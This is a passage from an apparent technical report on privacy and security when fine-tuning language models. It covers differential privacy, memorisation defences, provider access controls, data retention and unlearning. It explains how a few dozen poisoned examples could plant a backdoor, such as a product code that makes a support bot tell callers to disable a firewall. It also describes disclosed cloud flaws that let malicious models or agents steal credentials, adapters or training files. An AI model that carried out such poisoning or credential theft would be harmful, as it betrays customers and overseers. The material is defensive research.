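
A fine-tuned model can also retain distinctive facts that no detector would flag. In *Exploring the Empirical Privacy Landscape of Synthetic Data*, Zhao, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2026) built a file of 5,000 invented patient records and added 100 more, each naming a made-up medicine. They included each added record between one and 64 times, ran Privacy Filter over the file and fine-tuned two open-weight models. The filter left the medicine names in place, and the models generally learned them about as well as from the unredacted file.

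This shows that redaction doesn't protect facts outside the detector's categories, but not that the models could still link a medicine to a patient. A model trained without the patient's name may have learned the medicine's name without learning who took it.

### What differential privacy guarantees

Differential privacy needs no list of sensitive details. Let *D* be a training file and *D′* the same file with one record added or removed. A training method *A* is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set *S* of possible results,

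Pr[*A*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*A*(*D′*) ∈ *S*] + δ.

The probabilities come from the random choices in training. A small ε means nobody can learn much from the model about whether a given record was in the file. The second term, δ, is a small additional allowance, which researchers often set at 0.00001.

Suppose a model trained without Dana Whitlock's conversation would guess her address in one answer out of 100,000. With ε = 1, including the conversation can raise this to at most 2.7 in 100,000, plus δ. With ε = 8, a common setting in language-model experiments, e^ε is 2,981, so the limit is about 3%. Real leakage is usually far lower than this worst case, but the guarantee only rules out rates above the limit.

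The usual method is differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD), which changes each training step. The software draws a random batch of about *B* records and computes each record's gradient *g*ᵢ. It then clips each gradient to a maximum length *C*:

*ĝ*ᵢ = *g*ᵢ / max(1, ‖*g*ᵢ‖ / *C*).

With *C* = 1, a gradient of length 5 shrinks to length 1, and one of length 0.4 stays as it is. The software sums the clipped gradients, adds noise with standard deviation σ*C* to every weight's total, and divides by *B*. Clipping limits how much one record can contribute, so the noise can hide whether that record was included.

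Each step reveals a little more about the records, so an accounting procedure tracks the total over the whole run. The trainer chooses ε, δ, the batch size and the number of steps, and the procedure calculates the σ required. Large batches help because the noise is shared among more records. Zhao and colleagues used batches of about 512. At that size, the router firm's 4,500 conversations would give only about nine steps per epoch, compared with 500 at Microsoft's automatic batch size.

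### A customer with 40 conversations

This guarantee covers one record, but a guesthouse owner with a bad connection might have written to the firm 40 times. Removing her from the file means removing 40 records, and the inequality then applies 40 times in a row. For *k* records, as *Unraveling the Connections between Privacy and Certified Robustness in Federated Learning* (2022) sets out, the guarantee weakens to

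(*k*ε, δ(e^(*k*ε) − 1) / (e^ε − 1)).

With ε = 1 per record, a customer with 40 records has an ε of 40, and e⁴⁰ is about 2.4 × 10¹⁷. The group-privacy formula also multiplies δ by about 1.4 × 10¹⁷. If δ starts at 0.00001, the result is far above 1, and since no probability exceeds 1, the bound no longer limits anything. Tighter calculations exist for DP-SGD, so the true guarantee is better, but she still has much less protection than a customer who wrote once.

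User-level differential privacy gives each person the same guarantee. *Mind the Privacy Unit!* (Chua, Huang and colleagues, 2024) compares two ways to achieve it. The trainer can cap the number of records per person and add enough noise to protect a group of that many records. Alternatively, the software can sample people instead of records, average the gradients from several of each person's records, and clip that average once, so that someone with many records can't influence an update more than anyone else.

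Chua and colleagues found that differential privacy made a model perform much worse on the Enron emails, where one sender had written 5,049 messages and the median sender had written two. They fine-tuned a small GPT-2 model on at most ten emails per sender. Its perplexity (lower is better) was 19.5 without privacy, 28.5 at ε = 8 and 35.2 at ε = 1. On book summaries, with each book treated as one person, perplexity rose only from 25.6 without privacy to 27.3 at ε = 1.

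User-level differential privacy protects the people who contribute data better than the people the data describes. The Enron experiment counted each email sender as one user, so someone whom 20 colleagues wrote about would need a guarantee that covers all 20 colleagues together.

### The same limit applied to poison

If no small group of records can change the model much, then neither can a small group of poisoned ones. Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019), in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, turned this into a bound. Leaving δ aside, *k* poisoned examples can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most e^(*k*ε). To raise the chance of a bad answer from *p*₀ to *p*, an attacker therefore needs at least

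*k* = ln(*p* / *p*₀) / ε

examples, rounded up. Say a clean model would tell a caller who mentions the product code to switch off the firewall once in 10,000 times, and the attacker wants 80%. Then ln(0.8 / 0.0001) is about 9, so the attacker needs at least nine examples if ε = 1 and at least two if ε = 8. For a guarantee that 50 examples would not be enough, the firm would need ε below 0.18, which is much stricter than the settings in these language-model experiments.

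Differential privacy may protect against poisoning better than the theory guarantees. Ma and colleagues found that it did when they attacked simple models. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) describes a likely reason. Poisoned examples tend to have unusually large gradients that point in unusual directions, so clipping shrinks them and noise blurs them. But 50 clipped gradients that point the same way still add up, and the method treats 50 poisoned conversations the same as 50 honest ones about a new router. Formal guarantees against backdoors are also still far from ready for use in fine-tuning services. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) demonstrates them on handwritten digits and small photographs.

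With user-level privacy, *k* counts people instead of lines, so an attacker who submits 50 tickets from one account gets no more influence than the guarantee allows for one person. Differential privacy also limits the attack in *Truth Serum*, where poisoned examples make a model leak other people's records, because the guarantee holds for any training file, including a poisoned one.

### What differential privacy costs

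Szep and colleagues tried DP-SGD on the three datasets they had used to measure how often models complete people's names. They fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter Llama model at ε = 6.

| Task | Documents | Score without privacy | Score with ε = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying financial documents (accuracy) | about 30,000 | 0.872 | 0.748 |
| Extracting facts from pathology reports (*F*₁) | 2,553 | 0.862 | 0.551 |
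| Writing follow-up plans (similarity to the doctor's) | 26,306 | 0.715 | 0.699 |

The smallest file had the largest drop in score. File size may not be the only reason, since the three scores measure different things, but the router firm's 4,500 conversations are closest in number to the pathology reports.

For the follow-up plans, the model was given the preceding text and the first letter of each name. Differential privacy reduced the number of names it completed correctly from 46 to 27, averaged over repeated runs. Szep and colleagues say this reduction of about 40% leaves a lot of room for improvement. That may be too harsh, because the base model, which had never seen the records, completed 25, and differential privacy can't prevent guesses that a model could make without the records. At eight billion parameters, however, differential privacy made no difference on this test. The model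 completed 50 names correctly, compared with 48 after ordinary fine-tuning.

Zhao and colleagues also found that DP-SGD at ε = 8 protected the planted medicine names well, even with 64 copies of a record. However, they found that it left the models worse at predicting new patient records than most of the other methods did.

### Training the model not to repeat details

Other methods give up the formal guarantee to seek a better balance between privacy and task performance. Szep and colleagues used preference training after fine-tuning, with masked text as the preferred answer and the original as the rejected one. In the eight-billion-parameter model, this cut the number of correct names from 48 to three but lowered the task score from 0.739 to 0.701. In the smallest model, it worked about as well as differential privacy without lowering the task score. A customer could try this through any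 service that offers preference fine-tuning, but the rejected answers would put the personal data back in the uploaded file.

Defences can also backfire. Szep and colleagues added a penalty during fine-tuning to discourage models from learning names. The smallest model then completed names correctly 6,841 times, compared with 91 after ordinary fine-tuning in the same set of runs, although the 6,841 completions included only 142 distinct names.

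Ustaomeroglu and colleagues designed a more selective penalty, called TRAP. It builds on their way of measuring memorisation, which compares models trained on two halves of a file. The model for one half serves as a reference, and the real model trains on the other half with the loss

−log *p* + *w* × max(0, log *p* − log *q* − *c*),

where *p* and *q* are the probabilities that the real and reference models give to the correct next token, *w* sets the strength of the penalty and *c* is a threshold, usually zero. Words that both models expect, such as "Lane" in an address, incur little or no penalty. But if the real model gives Dana Whitlock's house number a probability of 0.6 and the reference gives 0.02, the difference in logarithms is 3.4 and the penalty applies. At *w* = 1, it exactly cancels the push to learn that token further. Nobody has to mark the sensitive words.

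In tests on student essays and medical cases, TRAP removed most of the memorisation with little loss of performance. Differential privacy reduced memorisation to the same level only by losing most of the gains from fine-tuning, and a dozen simpler methods hardly reduced it. One of these was Goldfish, which leaves a fixed selection of tokens out of the loss and also did poorly in the comparison by Zhao and colleagues. However, TRAP's final model learns from only half the data, which for the router firm means 2,250 conversations. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues also did not test TRAP against an attacker who adapts to it.

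### Rewriting the records

Synthetic data avoids training on the original text. Zhao and colleagues had a language model rewrite each patient record, either by simply paraphrasing it or by following an instruction to swap in plausible inventions for any rare details that might identify the patient. The paraphrases kept names, addresses and the made-up medicines. Replacing rare details gave better privacy than paraphrasing for every rewriting model they tried, usually with better performance, and offered the best balance of the two in the comparison. Its protection held even for records that appeared 64 times.

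In one of their examples, the original record describes a patient with high blood pressure, tooth decay and a prescription for the made-up medicine. The rewritten record keeps both conditions but replaces the medicine with imatinib, a real cancer drug. A model trained on many such records could learn false medical associations, and the performance tests measured how well the models predicted text, not whether their medical statements were true. A second language model that inspected the rewritten files ranked them well for privacy, but it gave higher quality ratings to files that produced worse-performing models. For the router firm, a rewrite that swaps one Wi-Fi setting for another would be harmful, because the model could learn the wrong setting.

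Rewriting gives no formal privacy guarantee, and the rewriting model processes every record in full. GPT-5.5 gave the best privacy, but a firm that uses it through OpenAI's interface has to send OpenAI its unredacted data. The small open-weight model Qwen3.5-4B can run on the firm's own machines. Models trained on its rewrites were more capable, but privacy was weaker.

Synthetic data can have a differential privacy guarantee if the model that generates it has one, because anything made from the output of a differentially private process keeps that guarantee. In 2023 work cited by Zhao and colleagues, Yue and colleagues fine-tuned a generator with differential privacy and then sampled new text from it. The router firm could train such a generator itself and upload only the generated conversations. Synthetic text isn't private by default, and other researchers have detected from generated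 text whether particular records were in the generator's training data.

### Who has to do the work

Customers are mostly responsible for redaction. OpenAI publishes Privacy Filter, which anyone can run without the text leaving their machine. OpenAI also uses a tuned version in its own privacy work, but this doesn't commit it to redacting customers' training files. De Bourcy and colleagues warn against treating the filter as a guarantee of anonymity and advise human review in sensitive fields such as medicine and law. Microsoft automatically checks training files, but not for personal data, so its customers have to run Presidio or another detector themselves. For Bedrock, AWS's *Providing secure access, usage, and implementation for generative AI model customization* makes the customer responsible for the training data and suggests Macie, a separate Amazon service that searches stored files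 for sensitive information.

Differential privacy is harder for a customer to add, because it clips gradients and adds noise inside the training loop. The AWS guidance covers encryption, access and network isolation but doesn't mention differential privacy. If a provider doesn't offer it, the customer can train an open-weight model with a library such as Opacus, which Szep and colleagues used, or upload text generated with differential privacy. Applying it only during training doesn't protect the uploaded file, where anyone with access can still read Dana Whitlock's address.

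## Who can reach the files and the models made from them

Dana Whitlock's address can end up in a line of the training file and in the weights of the fine-tuned model. Six groups of people or programs might reach the file or the weights.

| Who | What they might reach | What stands in the way |
|---|---|---|
| The customer's staff | The file, the model and its settings | Permissions that the customer sets |
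| The service's own account, which runs the job | The file during training, the model afterwards | Limits on that account's rights |
| The provider's staff | Flagged prompts and answers, perhaps more | System design, internal approval and logs |
| The base model's developer | Nothing, if another company runs the service | Separate accounts and contracts |
| Other customers | Nothing, unless the service has a flaw | Separate accounts or projects |
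| End users | Whatever the model repeats | The customer's choice of who may use it, and filters |

The router firm decides what its staff may open and who may use its chatbot. Other access depends largely on how the provider built the service. For example, a customer of OpenAI's own service can't keep the data from the model's developer, because OpenAI is both developer and provider.

### Amazon Bedrock, step by step

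A Bedrock customer keeps the training file in its own storage bucket (a container for files in Amazon's cloud) and lets Bedrock read it through a role, a set of permissions that a person or program can take on temporarily. AWS's *Model customization access and security* describes the two policies that define the role.

In the trust policy, the firm names Bedrock as the service that may take on the role, and can require that the job come from the firm's own account. This guards against the "confused deputy" problem, in which an outsider gets a trusted service to use its rights on the outsider's behalf. The permissions policy sets what the role allows. In AWS's template, the job can list and read files in the training bucket but can write only to a separate output bucket, so a faulty job can't alter the training file.

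When an employee submits a job, the training runs in an account that belongs to Amazon. HKU SPACE's *Security best practices to consider while fine-tuning models in Amazon Bedrock*, a repost of an AWS article, describes how the job starts in a "model deployment account", takes on the firm's role and fetches the file, over a private network connection if the firm has set one up. Bedrock has one such account per model developer in each region, according to AWS's *Data protection*. Amazon copies the developer's software into the account, but the developer can't access the account, so Meta can't see the prompts and answers if the firm fine-tunes Llama. Bedrock also doesn't pass training data to third parties, according to AWS's *Encryption of custom models*.

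Bedrock stores the finished model, encrypted, in a bucket that AWS controls. By default AWS also owns the encryption key, and the firm can't view the key or audit its use. The firm can instead manage its own key. That key encrypts a data key, which encrypts the model. Bedrock therefore needs Amazon's key service to decrypt the data key before it can use the model.

Bedrock's permission to use the key is called a grant. The primary grant lasts as long as the model is in use. Bedrock uses it to create secondary grants for single tasks, such as training or copying a model, and each ends with its task. If the firm revokes Bedrock's access to the key, Bedrock can no longer open the model. This is a good way to stop a model that may have a backdoor, because the firm can restore access if the suspicion proves wrong. Revoking access doesn't lock the training file, which has separate encryption settings.

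The firm can also use the key to give its employees different levels of access. A role that trains models needs permission to create grants and data keys, while a role that just queries a model needs only permission to decrypt. Bedrock stores a piece of encrypted text with each model and checks that the person's role can decrypt it. Amazon's logging service can record each new grant, with the role that requested it and the time.

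A customer-managed key lets the firm shut off access to the model and see when the key has been used. Bedrock can still read the weights, because it has to decrypt them to run the model.

### What the provider's staff can see

Amazon describes Bedrock's design as "zero operator access". AWS says the operators of Mantle, the engine that runs Bedrock's models, have no technical means of reaching customer data. AWS's *Endpoints supported by Amazon Bedrock* makes the same claim for every model on the service. But Mantle doesn't train models, so the claim is little evidence of who could reach a file during a training job.

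AWS also changed its policy on human review this year. In April, its *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* described the checks for misuse as fully automated, with no human review of prompts or answers. By October, AWS had added exceptions. Its staff may now review flagged traffic to two of Anthropic's newest models, Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, and Amazon temporarily stores flagged traffic to most OpenAI models. Amazon doesn't share this material with Anthropic or OpenAI. The exceptions don't cover the models AWS listed for fine-tuning in July, so they wouldn't affect the router firm yet. A firm that chose Bedrock because nobody would read its prompts should still check the policy again before changing models.

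Microsoft hosts OpenAI's models in its own cloud, where they don't interact with OpenAI's services. Microsoft says that neither OpenAI nor other customers can access a customer's training data, and that only that customer can use the fine-tuned model. The customer can add its own encryption key, as at Amazon, though some preview features may not support this.

Microsoft describes human review in more detail than Amazon does. Its reviewers can open prompts and answers only if the monitoring system has flagged them or they belong to a pattern that suggests abuse. A reviewer has to work from a secured computer, look up individual requests by their identifiers, and get a team manager to approve access for a limited time. For models deployed in the European Economic Area, the reviewers are located there too. Customers with approval to turn this review off can confirm that it is off by checking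 that "ContentLogging" is set to "false" in their account settings.

These rules cover the model's traffic, not the training file, but the traffic can include text from the file. If the router firm's model repeats Dana Whitlock's address from the file in a conversation that Microsoft flags, a reviewer may see it.

### Google and Fireworks AI

Google runs each fine-tuning job under a service account, an identity for software rather than a person. The default account is one that Google manages within the customer's project, the customer's separate area of Google's cloud, but the customer can substitute one with narrower rights. The employee who starts the job must have permission to act as that account, according to Google Cloud's *REST Resource*. Without this rule, anyone allowed to start a job could use the account to read files they can't open themselves.

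Google's documentation is inconsistent about which fine-tuning jobs support customer-managed encryption keys. *REST Resource* states that the key encrypts everything the job creates, and a code sample in Google Cloud's *Fine-tune Gemini using custom settings for advanced use cases* includes a key as an option. But Google Cloud's *CMEK* lists support only for fine-tuning two old text models and an image generator, and excludes jobs that run on Google's TPU chips. The router firm should ask Google which is right before it relies on a key. Where keys do apply, Google recommends managing them in a separate project, so that different people can control the keys and handle the data. If the customer disables the key, the platform takes the deployed model offline.

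Google promises not to train models on customer data without permission, but it may log prompts to look for abuse, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention*. Google also offers Access Transparency, which logs its staff's access to customer content. Google Cloud lists Access Transparency for the platform as a whole but warns that some generative AI features don't support every security control.

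Fireworks AI has retired dataset uploads, and customers now run the training script on their own machines or cloud accounts. The script reads the file there, converts the text to numbered tokens, and sends them to Fireworks one batch at a time. Fireworks points out that this is neither encryption nor anonymisation, since anyone with the matching tokenizer can turn the numbers back into the original text, including any addresses. By the end of the first epoch, Fireworks has received every line the script trains on. The company treats checkpoints and adapters as sensitive, and warns that its error logs can contain information from a request.

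When the customer keeps the training file, Fireworks has no copy for an intruder to edit before training. Nobody at Fireworks has the whole file to audit in advance either, so the customer has to do that. The old system let Fireworks read files directly from a customer's bucket, and those permissions stay active until the customer removes them. In August, Fireworks AI was still describing a check that the bucket had granted access to that customer's own Fireworks account. The check stopped one customer from training on data in another's bucket, which would be another case of the confused deputy problem.

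### Who may add or change a line

An attacker with write access to the training file can insert the 50 or so examples that a simple backdoor may need. AWS lists data poisoning as a risk of model customisation. It advises customers to give each role only the permissions it needs, log access to the storage buckets and keep earlier versions of files.

The router firm could use two buckets. The software that exports conversations can add files to an intake bucket but not change or delete existing ones. Two reviewers can copy approved lines into the training bucket, but the employees who start jobs and Bedrock's role can't write to it. Versioning keeps the old copy whenever someone replaces a file, so if a hash check shows a change, the firm can restore the version the reviewers approved.

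An insider might also edit the log. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NSA Issues Cybersecurity Guidance and Best Practices for AI Systems* (2025), a law firm's summary of guidance led by the US National Security Agency, recommends cryptographically signed, append-only ledgers for changes to data. One way to build such a ledger is to give entry *i* the hash

*h*ᵢ = *H*(*h*ᵢ₋₁, *e*ᵢ),

where *H* is the hash function, *e*ᵢ describes the change, and *h*ᵢ₋₁ is the hash of the previous entry. Altering entry 3 changes its hash and every later one. If the firm keeps a copy of the latest hash where the insider can't reach it, the altered history no longer matches.

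A log like this records accounts, so someone who steals a reviewer's password appears in it as the reviewer. It lists the export software as the writer of every line that comes from chatbot users, so the firm still needs its separate record of contributors.

Other parts of a job need the same protection. In Google's reinforcement fine-tuning, the grader can be a separate program that the job calls over the network. Someone who can update that program can change what the model learns, even after reviewers have approved everything else. For open models, Google also accepts the customer's own weights from a storage folder, so anyone who can write to that folder could swap in a base model with a backdoor.

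### Querying a model is a way of reading its file

AWS warns in *Encryption of custom models* that a fine-tuned model can "replay" some of its training data in its answers. Anyone allowed to query the model may therefore be able to read parts of the training file. Employees of the firm that fine-tuned the model are well placed to extract this data, because they already know a good deal about one another and about the firm's customers.

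Suppose the router firm trains one model on two files. The first holds the 4,500 support conversations, which 40 support staff may read. The second holds 500 questions that employees have sent to the personnel department, some about illness or pay, which five people may read. Two managers belong to both groups. Once the model is running, all 40 support staff can ask it why a named colleague was away in March. The storage permissions still prevent 38 of them from opening the personnel file, but the model has no record of which file a fact came from, and permission to query it covers everything it has learned.

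A cautious rule is to let people query a model only if they may read every file that went into it:

people who may query = (readers of file 1) ∩ (readers of file 2).

Here the rule would let only the two managers use the model, which would make it almost useless. The firm should instead train two models, one on each file, and give the 40 people access to the first and the five people access to the second. With LoRA, these can be two adapters on the same base model. On Bedrock, the firm can encrypt each model with its own key and let each group's role decrypt only that group's model.

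Separation works only if the software chooses the adapter based on the user's login. If it chooses based on the wording of the question, a support agent could phrase a question to reach the personnel model. The firm also has to train each adapter from the base model. Google lets customers further train a model they have already fine-tuned, and a support model built on the personnel model could retain some personnel data. Permission to train a model further needs at least as much care as permission to query it, since Li, Chen and colleagues used further training to recover email addresses that a model had stopped outputting.

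Splitting the data also has a drawback for privacy. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues found that models memorise more from small files, so a model trained on the 500 personnel questions alone may retain more about each person than the combined model would. However, far fewer people can query it, and they are already allowed to read the file.

For a public chatbot, the rule permits only data that the firm would show to anyone, which excludes Dana Whitlock's address. The firm can keep addresses in its customer database and have the chatbot look up a single record after the customer logs in. The database software should enforce that limit, because fine-tuning can make a model less reliable at identifying what it may disclose.

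### Flaws that opened the barriers

Security researchers have repeatedly found ways around these separations. They tested the flaws in their own accounts and reported them to the companies, so the cases show what an attacker could have reached, but there is no evidence that one did. Most of the cases below concern Google's Vertex AI, now called the Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform, and come from Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks. The focus on Google may reflect where Unit 42 looked more than how Google compares with its rivals.

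In 2024, the security company Wiz found that customers of SAP's AI Core service could have reached other customers' sensitive data. It was the third AI service in which Wiz had found such a failure, after Hugging Face and Replicate, according to SC Media's *SAP AI Core flaws show risks of training AI in shared environments*. Wiz argues that these services are especially vulnerable because they run models supplied by customers, and a model can contain arbitrary code. A service that accepts only text files for training gives attackers fewer opportunities to run their own code.

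Unit 42's *ModeLeak*, covered by The Hacker News (2024), describes two flaws in Vertex AI. The first let someone with permission to run custom training code take over the service's own account. That account had far more rights than the job needed, and could read, change and delete everything in the project's storage buckets. An attacker with that access could have leaked or poisoned the router firm's training file.

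An attacker could exploit the second flaw if an employee downloaded a malicious model from a public site and deployed it. Once running, the model could copy every other model deployed in the project, including the adapters of fine-tuned language models, which even their owner couldn't export from Google's console. A thief who also had the base model could combine it with the adapters and query the result without limits or logs. Google fixed both flaws. Unit 42 advises customers to let very few people deploy models in a project that holds sensitive ones, and to keep test projects separate from live ones.

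Two flaws from 2026 let attackers reach other customers' files because Google's software gave storage buckets predictable names. Bucket names are unique across Google's cloud, so an attacker could claim a name before the victim did and receive the victim's files. NVD's *CVE-2026-2473 Detail*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, describes the first flaw, which was in a feature for tracking experiments and let an outsider steal or poison models and run code in another customer's environment. Google has patched it, and the February record from GCVE (2026) lists no known exploitation.

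The second flaw was in the Python software that customers use to upload models. *Pickle in the Middle* (Hadad, 2026) explains that the software checked that a bucket existed but not who owned it. Hadad's test attack replaced an uploaded model within 1.4 seconds, before Google's service had read it. When the victim deployed the replacement, its code ran and could read other models deployed in the same Google-managed project. The attack worked only if the customer hadn't chosen a bucket and their default bucket didn't exist yet. Google added a random string to the default bucket's name on 31 March and an ownership check on 15 April. Customers need version 1.148.0 or later to get both.

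This attack replaced whole models rather than training files, and it worked because the model was in pickle, a Python format that can run code as it loads. AWS recommends Safetensors, a format that stores only numbers, for models that customers import into Bedrock. Safetensors prevents hidden code from running but doesn't remove a backdoor in the weights.

Default permissions can expose training files. Unit 42's *Double Agents*, from March 2026, examined AI agents that customers build and run on Vertex AI. An agent built to be malicious could obtain the credentials of the account Google had assigned to it, and that account could read every storage bucket in the customer's project. If the router firm had kept its training file in the same project as an unrelated scheduling agent, that agent, if compromised, could have read all 5,000 conversations. Google responded by documenting the account's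 rights more clearly and recommending that customers supply their own account with only the permissions the agent needs. Customers who keep the default account have to check what it can read.

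## How long files are kept and what deletion removes

At most fine-tuning services, a training file stays in storage until the customer deletes it. Deleting it prevents an intruder who later gets into the storage bucket from reading it, but a model trained on the file keeps working and retains whatever it has memorised.

### The providers' stated rules

OpenAI keeps uploaded files and the data from fine-tuning jobs until the customer deletes them, though the customer can set a file to expire. OpenAI also logs API use to look for abuse, and these logs may include prompts and answers. It keeps the logs for up to 30 days by default, or longer if the law requires it, for example under a court order, or if OpenAI reasonably needs them to protect its services or other people.

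Some approved OpenAI customers have Zero Data Retention, under which eligible features don't store their content. File uploads and fine-tuning jobs aren't eligible. If a hospital with this arrangement uploads 20,000 patient letters for fine-tuning, OpenAI stores the file until the hospital deletes it or it expires. The arrangement only keeps the hospital's content out of the abuse logs. Together AI similarly turns on zero data retention for new customers by default, but keeps files uploaded for fine-tuning until the customer deletes them.

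AWS stores no training or validation data in Bedrock after the job ends, but the original file is still in the customer's own bucket. Oracle's *Data Handling in Generative AI* describes a similar rule, under which Oracle deletes the data from the training machines as soon as training finishes.

Google Cloud makes a second, transformed copy of the dataset and stores it and the tuned model in the region where the job runs. It gives no retention period for either. In its guidance on zero data retention, Google Cloud sets time limits for caches and agent sessions but none for tuning data.

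Mistral AI's *Privacy Policy* (2025) commits the company to keeping fine-tuning data only until the customer deletes it or closes the account. But the policy does not cover companies that process personal data in the course of business, so the router firm would need to find the same commitment in its contract. Fireworks' *Secure Training* still describes the dataset uploads that the company has retired. When customers run the training script themselves, Fireworks stores no dataset but keeps checkpoints and logs for 30 days, or less if the customer asks.

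| Provider | Training file | Fine-tuned model | Logs | Date of the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Until deleted or expired | Period not stated | Up to 30 days by default | Undated, after September 2026 |
| AWS (Bedrock) | Not stored after the job | Customer can delete it | Not stated | Undated |
| Microsoft | Until deleted | Customer can delete it at any time | Period not stated | October 2025 |
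| Google Cloud | Period not stated | Period not stated | Period not stated | Undated |
| Mistral AI | Until deleted or account closed | Customer can delete it | 30 days | November 2025 |
| Together AI | Until deleted | Not stated | Prompts not stored by default for new customers | Undated |
| Fireworks | No dataset stored | Checkpoints kept 30 days | 30 days | Undated |
| Oracle | Deleted from the training machines after the job | Not stated | Prompts and answers not stored | Undated |

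Providers can change undated rules without leaving an obvious trace. A customer who may later have to explain its choice should save a copy of the rules on the day it uploads a file.

### What else the provider may do with the data

By default, OpenAI (2026) does not train its models on business customers' data, including data sent through the API. Microsoft, Google and Together AI also require permission before training their models on customer data. AWS uses a customer's fine-tuning file only to fine-tune that customer's model, and Fireworks rules out training its own or shared models on such files.

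Mistral has more exceptions. Under its privacy policy, it does not train on data from the paid API, but it may train on inputs and outputs from its free mode unless the customer opts out. On any plan, a user who rates an answer and adds a comment allows Mistral to use the answer and the prompt to improve its models. If a support agent gives a thumbs down to a reply containing Dana Whitlock's address and explains why, Mistral may use the address for that purpose.

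OpenAI also invites customers to share fine-tuning data, according to its *Sharing feedback, evaluation and fine-tuning data, and API inputs and outputs*. Sharing is off by default. An organisation's account owner can turn it on for all or some projects, unless the account has Zero Data Retention. OpenAI may use the shared data to study how customers use its models, measure quality and inform future training. In return, it charges less for running models produced by shared reinforcement fine-tuning jobs.

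A customer who opts in confirms that it has permission to share the data. OpenAI asks customers to leave out sensitive, confidential or proprietary information, which a file of support conversations is likely to contain. It tries to reduce the amount of personal information in the data before training on it, but redaction tools often miss names and addresses. The owner can opt out at any time, but OpenAI doesn't promise to remove previously shared data from models trained on it.

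The router firm would get the discount, but Dana Whitlock would bear much of the privacy risk. If a general-purpose model memorised her address, deleting the firm's private model would not remove the address from the general-purpose one. The offer will end soon, because customers can't start new fine-tuning jobs after early January.

### Files left behind when OpenAI's service closes

OpenAI has said when training will end and when the base models will shut down, but not when it will delete training files or fine-tuned weights. Its retention rules suggest that the files will stay until customers delete them, even after the models trained on them stop working.

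How long OpenAI keeps the weights of fine-tuned models is less clear. A reply in *How long are fine tuned models retained?*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, said that fine-tuned models had no defined retention period and had generally stayed available for some time after OpenAI deprecated their base model. The reply isn't an official commitment, and the question was about GPT-3.5. But OpenAI may sell some customers dedicated capacity after a shutdown date, which suggests that it doesn't delete every model's weights on that date.

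Under contract terms in force since January 2026, OpenAI returns or deletes a customer's personal data after the agreement ends, if the customer tells it to (OpenAI, 2025). A firm that replaces its fine-tuned GPT-4.1 with an ordinary GPT-6 model still has an agreement with OpenAI, so the end of fine-tuning doesn't trigger this clause.

The router firm should therefore list the files, models and checkpoints in each of its projects before January and delete those it no longer needs. If it wants to reuse the training file elsewhere, one copy in its own storage is enough.

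### One person's record after a deletion request

Suppose Dana Whitlock asks the router firm on 1 March to erase her data. The firm may need to keep an invoice for tax purposes, but it has no reason to keep the conversation about her parcel.

Deletion should start with the support system, because otherwise the next export will put the conversation back into a training file. It should then cover the copies in the intake and training buckets, any spreadsheets the reviewers made, and the 500 conversations held back for testing. A search for "Whitlock" will miss messages she signed "Dana". The firm can find those using its record of who contributed each line, but that record won't help it find a message in which a neighbour mentions her.

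The firm keeps old versions of its files so that it can undo tampering, but those versions still contain her address. In Amazon's storage service, an ordinary delete command in a versioned bucket hides the file but leaves the earlier versions in place. The firm can set old versions to expire after, say, 30 days, but then it has only that long to notice an edit and restore the original. The signed list of hashes is less of a problem because a hash doesn't reveal the text, although someone who already had the exact line could confirm that it was in the file.

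The firm will normally have to delete the whole file it uploaded to the provider and, if it still needs one, upload a new version without her data. Google Cloud typically takes about two months to remove deleted data from its active systems, but its backup systems keep snapshots for up to 180 days. If that period starts on 1 March, it ends on 28 August. OpenAI specifies a 30-day delay for deleting objects created with its Assistants feature, but gives no such figure for training files.

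Abuse logs expire on their own schedule, normally after 30 days. If a caller got Dana Whitlock's address from the chatbot on 28 February, OpenAI's log of that conversation would normally be gone by 30 March. But if the firm leaves the model running and it repeats her address on 20 April, the new log entry can last until 20 May. The firm may also save that conversation for its next training file, which would put her address back in the data the firm had removed it from.

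### Why the model stays the same

During training, the software uses the file to calculate changes to the weights. Once training is over, the model answers questions without the file. If θ₀ stands for the weights at the start, η for the learning rate and *g*₁, *g*₂, … for the average gradient of each batch, plain gradient descent gives

θ = θ₀ − η(*g*₁ + *g*₂ + … + *g*₁₅₀₀)

after the router firm's 1,500 adjustments. Deleting the file changes none of these numbers.

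Dana Whitlock's conversation was in three of the 1,500 batches, once per epoch, and made up a ninth of each. Subtracting those three direct contributions would leave its indirect effects in place, because each gradient depends on the weights at that moment. If her conversation first came up in batch 200, it slightly changed the weights that the software used to calculate the next 1,300 gradients. The provider would also need to have saved her gradients, and training software commonly uses more complicated update rules, which carry information over from one step to the next.

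AWS recommends a simpler remedy for customers who have trained on confidential data by mistake, which is to delete the model, filter the data out of the file and train a new model. The router firm would also have to delete any saved checkpoints and any later model trained on top of the old one. It would need to check any model trained on the old model's answers too, since those answers may have included her address.

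Google Cloud's *Delete a model from Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform Model Registry* tells customers to remove a model from live use before deleting it. Deletion also removes all the model's versions and evaluations. For models in Microsoft's wider catalogue that run as a hosted service, Microsoft's *Data, privacy, and security for use of models through the model catalog* says customers can delete a fine-tuned version at any time but cannot download it, so there should be no copy on an employee's laptop.

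Adapters make it practical to delete what a model has learned from one customer. Google Cloud (2024) keeps what Gemini learns from each customer's data in a separate adapter layer, so it can delete that layer without retraining Gemini.

### Retraining only part of the data

Researchers call retraining without a person's record exact unlearning, because the new model was never trained on it. *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2021) proposed a method called SISA that reduces the computation this takes. The trainer splits the file into parts and trains a separate model on each. When someone asks for deletion, the trainer removes that person's record and retrains only the model that used the part containing it.

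With the router firm's 4,500 conversations in ten parts of 450, the cost in conversations processed over three epochs is

whole file: 4,499 × 3 = 13,497

one part: 449 × 3 = 1,347.

Retraining one part costs 90% less than training on the whole file. If the full job cost $120, the average price of a job in the study by Egler and colleagues, retraining one part would cost about $12.

SISA can save a little more by dividing each part into slices. The software trains on the first slice, then on the first two, and so on, saving a checkpoint each time. To delete a record, it returns to the checkpoint from before that record's slice came in. With *R* equal slices and the same number of epochs at each stage, the average share of the work to repeat is

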